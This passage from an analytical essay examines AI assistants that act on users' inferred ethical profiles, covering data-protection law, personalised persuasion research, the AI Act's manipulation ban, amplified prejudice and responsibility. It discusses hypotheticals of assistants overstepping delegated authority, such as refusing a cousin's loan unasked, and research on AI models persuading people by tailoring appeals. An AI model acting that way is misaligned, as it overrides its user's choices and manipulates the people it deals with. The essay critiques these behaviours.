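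In Stanford's 2026 account of the study, Cheng raises a related worry, that sycophancy will make people lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. This is plausible, but each of her experiments involved a single session, so they couldn't measure a loss of skill. Lara and Deckers' point about an advisor that stops working is also a weaker claim than deskilling, because a user who hasn't improved by then hasn't necessarily got worse.

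The risk probably depends on what the assistant takes over. Someone who has thought carefully about carbon offsets learns little from ticking the same box for the thirtieth time. Elena learns more when she turns down a friend in her own words and deals with the friend's reaction. If her assistant writes every apology and refusal, she gets less practice at handling these situations, even if each message expresses her values perfectly. The assistant could leave these messages to her by default and offer comments on her drafts.

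Little evidence is available on whether either kind of adviser improves anyone's judgement. Lara and Deckers point to older teaching programs as forerunners of theirs. One concerned Dax Cowart, a burns patient who wanted to refuse treatment. It repeatedly asked students whether his doctors should let him die, and after each answer showed them other perspectives that might change their minds. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus called SocrAI promising but said nobody had developed it commercially, although companies had contacted Lara. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an attempt to build an advisor from several language models.

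Cheng and colleagues' live experiment would be a good basis for a longer trial. Each participant could discuss a real conflict with one of four assistants: a sycophantic one, one that applied the participant's own stated standards, one that gave everyone the same verdict, or one that only asked questions. A month later, the researchers could give participants a new conflict to handle without help, and ask the other person in the original conflict whether the participant had apologized.

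## Privacy, manipulation, harm to others and responsibility

An ethical profile can do harm even if its owner's judgement doesn't get worse. Other people may read it or use it to persuade her, and acting on the preferences in it may harm strangers. When the assistant makes a bad choice for her, it may be unclear who is responsible.

### Whether a profile reveals philosophical beliefs

Suppose an assistant has recorded that the woman with the €100 ticket pays carbon contributions under €10, turns off her ad blocker for independent newspapers and gives up her place to people in wheelchairs. She might mention any one of these facts to a colleague, but a stranger who had all three and fifty more like them could make a good guess at how she votes.

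Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of personal data unless a listed exception applies. These categories, which Bräutigam quotes in *What is in a name?*, include health, political opinions and "religious or philosophical beliefs".

The GDPR doesn't define a philosophical belief, but a British employment case offers a comparison. After losing his job at a property company, Tim Nicholson claimed it had discriminated against him because he believed people had a moral duty to limit climate change. He had acted on this belief by giving up air travel, among other things. In Grainger v Nicholson (2009), the appeal tribunal ruled that a belief like his could count as philosophical. It had to be genuine, coherent and serious, and concern a weighty aspect of human life. A mere opinion based on the information available at the time would not qualify.

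This suggests when data might count as revealing a person's beliefs, though it isn't EU data protection law. One ticked carbon box reveals very little, since the woman may have ticked it by mistake. A profile built from the L'Aquila questionnaire reveals much more, because it draws on her reasons as well as her choices. The better a profile captures how a person makes decisions, the harder it is to deny that it reveals her beliefs.

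She may never have stated any of these beliefs, so it matters whether Article 9 covers beliefs that a company infers. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of this information online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner, which could reveal the declarant's sexual orientation. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the notion of special* explains that the Court held that sensitive data include data that may indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation, political opinions or trade union membership. Article 9 also lists philosophical beliefs, so the same reasoning probably covers them.

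Later rulings leave a provider little room to argue that keeping its profiles private puts them outside the judgment, even though the questions before the Court concerned only online publication. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* cites Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), in which the Court recognised that online activity can reveal sensitive information when a company collects and combines data from websites and apps. The Court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so a provider can't avoid it by admitting that its inferences are often wrong. In the Lindenapotheke case of 2024, the Court treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though customers might be buying them for somebody else.

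No court appears to have ruled on an ethical profile, but a provider would be wise to assume that Article 9 applies. The provider would then usually need the user's explicit consent. Article 9 makes no exception for a contract to provide her with an assistant, and accepting general terms at sign-up would probably not be explicit enough.

### What the EU's amendments would change

The European Commission nearly removed much of this protection in 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a draft of its plan to simplify digital law would have limited the special protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive characteristic. A page of inferences about the woman's conscience would have lost its protection, unlike a note in which she had written "I'm a Quaker".

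The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal that November. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chaired the umbrella group of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

One of the published proposal's new exceptions for AI would let sensitive data remain in an AI dataset or model when removing them would take disproportionate effort. This should not help a company that deliberately builds an ethical profile, since it can easily delete the file. But it could matter if the company had also used a user's conversations to train a model that all its users share. If she withdrew her consent, the company might delete her profile but say that it could not reasonably remove her beliefs from the model.

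The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position that the member states' governments had agreed on 21 October. They would keep the exception for AI but add safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so negotiations on the final text could not begin. The separate AI Omnibus, in force since July 2026, lets companies use sensitive data more widely to detect and correct bias in AI systems, which is a different purpose from running somebody's assistant. The 2022 ruling still stands for now.

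Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the Council's position also includes a new article on data in which a code replaces the person's name. Under that article, the same data could be personal for the company that holds the key to the code but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An advertiser that bought coded ethical profiles might therefore argue that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

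European Law Blog criticises a similar provision in the Commission's version, because a lasting code lets a company single someone out and follow her without knowing her name. It also points out that a person who asks to see her data may have to prove that the data are about her, and may need to see them to do so.

### Her phone or the provider's servers

A provider that stores ethical profiles on its own servers can restore them when users lose their phones, and can correct an error in thousands of profiles at once. But a single break-in can expose every user's profile, which could contain material nearly as intimate as therapy notes. In 2020, a blackmailer with stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, threatened to publish patients' session notes unless they paid him.

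Governments may also want them. European Law Blog mentions a 2025 Hungarian law that restricted Pride events and authorised facial recognition to identify attendees. Such a government would presumably also want to know whose assistants had donated to the organisers.

If each profile stays on its user's phone, a thief has to attack one phone at a time, and a government can't obtain a million profiles with one order. The provider also has less opportunity to use them for its own purposes. But a controlling husband who knows his wife's passcode could read her profile in a few minutes, and he may be a greater danger to her than a distant company.

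Storing the profile on the phone also protects it less than it seems to if the assistant's language model runs on the provider's servers, because the profile has to leave the phone whenever the model uses it. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* raises a similar problem with a proposed rule on biometric checks, which requires people to have "sole control" over the means of verification. It is doubtful that people still have sole control once a cloud provider helps to store or process the data.

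A small program on the phone could send the provider only the profile entry that a task requires, such as "pay up to €10 for carbon". This is probably the best compromise at present, but a provider that kept these entries could reassemble most of the profile after a few hundred tasks. The provider would have to delete each entry after the task, and users would have to trust that it did.

No way of storing a profile hides the user's choices from the people they affect. The airline learns that the woman paid, and can draw conclusions from that. The profile may also contain information about people who never agreed to be in it. If an assistant has learned that Elena always makes time for her brother because he is depressed, it is storing information about his health as well as her values.

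### Which moral appeal will work

Marta and Jonas, the travellers who each pay €5 for carbon, show why a persuader would want their profiles. Marta values the contribution at €8 because she thinks the scheme has an 80% chance of working. If the airline convinced her that it was certain to work, she would value it at €40 × 0.25 = €10. A certificate from a respected auditor might therefore persuade her to pay €9, but no evidence of the scheme's reliability would persuade her to pay €12. Jonas would pay €12 if the airline reminded him that the emissions were his own, but that reminder wouldn't work on Marta, and the certificate wouldn't work on him.

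If Jonas's assistant pays whenever a charge concerns harm that he has caused, the airline can get an ordinary fee paid by describing it that way, without having to persuade Jonas himself. He might learn of the payment only from his bank statement.

There is evidence that matching an appeal to people's morals can persuade them. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that American conservatives were usually less concerned about the environment than liberals, but that a message presenting pollution as a contamination of something pure largely eliminated the difference. Researchers call this moral reframing. A persuader who knew which moral considerations each person responds to could reframe a message for each of them individually.

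Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder form of personalisation in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate topics such as whether students should wear school uniforms, either with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

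When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who knew nothing about them. This means GPT-4 won about 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the information, it did not do significantly better than people, and people gained no significant advantage from having it.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) reached a much less alarming conclusion about personalisation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Giving a model information about the participant shifted opinions by less than one extra point on a 100-point scale. Telling it to fill its arguments with facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and training a model specifically to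 persuade could have an even larger effect. Telling a model to use moral reframing shifted opinions less than simply telling it to be persuasive.

The results conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues' 81% comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal information with people who didn't, so it includes any general advantage GPT-4 has over people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without the information, which isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi and colleagues also spread their participants over twelve conditions, and their estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). An odds ratio and a shift in points also aren't directly comparable, since a small average shift can noticeably change the odds.

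The kind of conversation may matter too. Salvi and colleagues' debates had a fixed sequence of short statements. In a freer conversation, people tell the model what worries them and it can respond to that, so information about them supplied in advance adds less.

Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study is better evidence of how much a persuader gains from knowing a few facts about someone in a single political conversation. It found a greater danger in the methods that made models more persuasive, which tended to make them less accurate. But neither study gave the persuader a detailed record of someone's moral choices or followed people for months. An assistant that knows when Jonas feels guilty, and deals with him every day, might have more influence than either study measured, though nobody seems to have tested this.

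A profile can also protect its owner. If Jonas's assistant reads the airline's page for him and reports only that an optional €12 charge goes to a tree-planting company, he never sees the appeal to his conscience. Such protection was close to the original purpose of the L'Aquila group's exoskeleton. The protection works only while the assistant serves Jonas rather than a company that earns a commission on the trees.

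### The ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

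The ban applies even if the provider doesn't intend the distortion, as long as the system has that effect. But the airline's appeal to Jonas would almost certainly be legal, because the emissions really are his, he can still decide sensibly, and €12 is not a significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, should also not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

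However, a provider that used a million profiles to get an extra €12 from each person would take in €12 million without significantly harming any of them. The recitals mention harm that accumulates over time in connection with vulnerable people. This might cover someone in debt whose assistant kept appealing to her generosity, but Jonas has no obvious vulnerability other than his conscience.

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, may help more in some cases. It forbids online platforms to target advertisements through profiling that uses special categories of data, even if the user consents. If an ethical profile reveals a person's philosophical beliefs, a social network is not allowed to use it to choose her advertisements. A private assistant might fall outside this rule, because the law defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public. A simpler safeguard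 would be for providers not to use ethical profiles in any system that sells things, including their own recommendations.

### Small prejudices at scale

Jennifer Doleac and Luke Stein advertised iPods on local American websites for a study published in 2013. Each advertisement had a photograph of the iPod held in a hand that was light-skinned, dark-skinned, or light-skinned with a tattoo on the wrist. Advertisements with the dark-skinned hand received 13% fewer responses and 17% fewer offers than those with the light-skinned hand without a tattoo, and the tattoo had an effect of similar size.

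Probably few of these buyers would have said they avoided people with tattoos. An assistant that learned from their behaviour could pick up the pattern anyway and apply it to every seller it considered.

It could also make the pattern stronger. Suppose a thousand buyers each pass over a tattooed seller 60% of the time when there is an equally good alternative. He still gets about 400 of them. If each buyer's assistant always makes the choice its user would most probably have made, it will be right about that user 60% of the time, but the seller will lose all thousand buyers.

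People usually have to make some effort to act on their prejudices. A woman who refuses to swap places with the tattooed man in the wheelchair has to do it in front of him, and perhaps others who disapprove. Her assistant can refuse a hundred such requests without her knowing, and the man learns only that no earlier slot was available. The L'Aquila group wanted to bring personal ethics back into processes that software had made rigid. Doing so through an assistant would also bring back personal prejudice, without the embarrassment that used to discourage people from acting on it.

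### Whether a tool should be neutral

Donati and colleagues accept that their approach will also empower people whose values are opposed to one another. They call this neutrality "a burden that we have to accept" and defend it with their comparison to a free press.

The best reason to agree with them is that somebody would have to choose a non-neutral assistant's values. In many places, a company that screened out unpopular preferences would screen out those of religious minorities and gay people long before it screened out a dislike of tattoos.

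But the comparison with the press has limits. A newspaper publishes under its own name, so readers can answer it and anyone it insults knows whom to blame. An assistant refuses in private, and the man in the wheelchair can't answer a preference nobody has told him about. The press also mostly offers opinions, whereas the assistant takes away a place in the queue. The assistant is more like a secretary, whom people expect to object to some instructions.

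The fixed limits that Donati and colleagues rely on are necessary, but they wouldn't stop a callous preference that the law permits, such as the refusal to swap.

Iason Gabriel's objection, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), applies more directly. He compares several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and the preferences she would have if she were better informed. He argues that none of these is enough, because people may want things that harm them, may have lowered their hopes to fit bad circumstances, or may want to harm others. Somebody therefore has to judge the preferences themselves. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair, rather than have engineers impose the moral theory they think is true.

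Donati and colleagues cite Gabriel and largely concede the point. They say that empowerment is a means of giving users a voice against more powerful systems, not an end in itself. They add that even dubious preferences can help people reflect on the tension between individual morality and shared norms. This is a good defence of the questionnaire, but it is less convincing for an assistant, which elicits preferences to act on them.

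The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. The woman who would swap with anyone except a tattooed man has an external preference, because her decision depends on who would get her place rather than on keeping it herself. A designer could detect this by changing only the other person's appearance and seeing whether the assistant's choice changed.

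But an assistant can't ignore all external preferences. Wanting the man to have the earlier slot because he needs it is also a preference about what somebody else gets, and without such preferences the assistant would have little soft ethics to learn. So the designer has to judge that need is a good reason to treat people differently and that a tattoo is a bad one.

An assistant could make this judgement without forbidding anything. It could refuse to infer preferences against kinds of people from a user's behaviour, and act on one only if the user stated it. A woman who had to write "never swap with people who have tattoos" might be ashamed and delete it. If she insisted, the assistant could leave the request for her to answer. She would be as free as she was before she had an assistant, and would lose only the convenience. A company could still draw up a bad list of suspect preferences,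 so it should publish the list and let people argue about it.

### Who answers for an inferred choice

Elena is asleep when her cousin messages her to ask for €300 towards his rent. Her assistant has seen her refuse several people who asked for loans, so it politely refuses him too. He borrows the money elsewhere at a ruinous interest rate. He blames Elena, Elena says she never saw the message, and the company says its software followed her profile.

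If the assistant had paid for something instead of refusing, the law would probably hold Elena to the purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, software acting for two parties can form a contract even if no one has looked at the terms. This rule makes sense for the other party, who can't know what is in her profile. It doesn't settle whether she can recover the money from the provider.

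Elena's chances of that may be poor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not an unwanted €5 charge or a quarrel with a cousin. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. For most of an assistant's small moral mistakes, she would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

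The moral question is about control. Donati and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that meaningful human control is necessary to avoid gaps in responsibility, where a system does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Elena has a lot of control over a rule she wrote herself. If she had told the assistant to refuse all loans, she would be responsible for the refusal and would owe her cousin the explanation.

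She has much less control over an inference she has never seen. The provider chose the method, decided how sure the assistant should be before acting, and could have made the assistant wait until morning, so the provider should bear most of the responsibility for a wrong inference. If it had shown her the entry "refuses loans to family" and she had approved it, they would share the responsibility. EXOSOUL offers to free producers from liability by relying on users' stated ethics, but this doesn't work for an inferred preference, because she never stated it.

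Elena bears some of the blame even though she was asleep, because she gave the assistant permission to answer her family and could have kept it out of such conversations. But people can take responsibility for a risk only if they understand it, and "manage my messages" doesn't obviously include deciding whether a relative can pay his rent.

### Predicting a choice and making it

Suppose the inference was correct, and Elena would have refused her cousin if she had been awake. He could still reasonably object that she hadn't refused him herself, because a program had done it on the grounds that she would.

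Medical ethicists have debated a similar problem for years. When a patient can't decide about treatment, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of such guesses and found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what people with similar characteristics want.

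Critics objected that this would not respect the patient as an individual. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compared it to "naked statistical evidence" in court. If 90% of spectators at a match got in without paying, no court should convict one of them on that figure alone, even though he is probably guilty. Likewise, the fact that most women of a patient's age refuse a treatment seems the wrong kind of reason to withhold it from her.

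Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) offered a partial answer in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed a language model trained further on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts and earlier decisions about treatment. It would base its predictions on her words and choices instead of her age group, so they could reflect her own values and reasons. They argued that the predictor is technically feasible and could relieve families of some of the burden of guessing. It was only a proposal, so nobody knew whether it would do better than 68%.

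An ethical profile resembles this personalised version and can also partly answer Sharadin's objection. The assistant refused Elena's cousin because of what Elena had done, not because 70% of people her age refuse to lend money to relatives. The objection would apply if the assistant had filled a gap in her profile with an average of other users.

The medical argument is weaker when applied to the assistant, because the patient can't choose for herself. Somebody has to decide for her, so a prediction is useful if it is better than a relative's guess. The assistant could have waited seven hours for Elena to wake up and asked her. The medical predictor would also advise a human decision-maker, who could disagree with it and would be accountable for the result.

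A person gives permission, makes a commitment or accepts a burden by actually choosing, so even a perfect prediction of her choice can't replace the choice itself. Dworkin made this point about imaginary agreements when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a neighbour takes someone's bicycle and correctly says that she would have lent it to him, he has still taken it without permission.

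People do, however, give others permission in advance to guess what they want and act on it. If Elena asks a friend to order for her at a restaurant, the friend may choose the fish because Elena usually likes it. The request entitles the friend to order, even if she guesses wrong. Knowing Elena's tastes helps her choose well, but even perfect knowledge of them wouldn't entitle her to order without being asked.

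Likewise, predicting a user's decisions accurately doesn't give an assistant permission to make more of them. If she has told it to handle carbon contributions as she would, it may pay €5 when it is 80% sure she would, and if it is wrong, she has had bad luck or poor service. But if she has never let it decide about loans, it should not refuse her cousin one, even when it is 99% sure she would.

Some acts can't be delegated in this way because their value depends on the person performing them. If Elena's assistant accurately predicts that she would apologise to a friend and sends the message before she has thought about it, the message is only a prediction. It becomes an apology only if Elena reads it and means it. The same is true of forgiving somebody or making an important promise.

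To work out afterwards who was responsible, people need a record of what the assistant did, which entry in the user's ethical profile it relied on, and whether the user had stated that entry or the software had inferred it. Elena could use such a record to show her cousin that she hadn't turned him down, and to show the provider which inference to correct. But a complete log of a user's moral choices and reasons reveals as much as the profile does, so it needs the same protection. It would be safest on Elena's own phone, stored so that she could show her cousin or the provider one log entry at a time.
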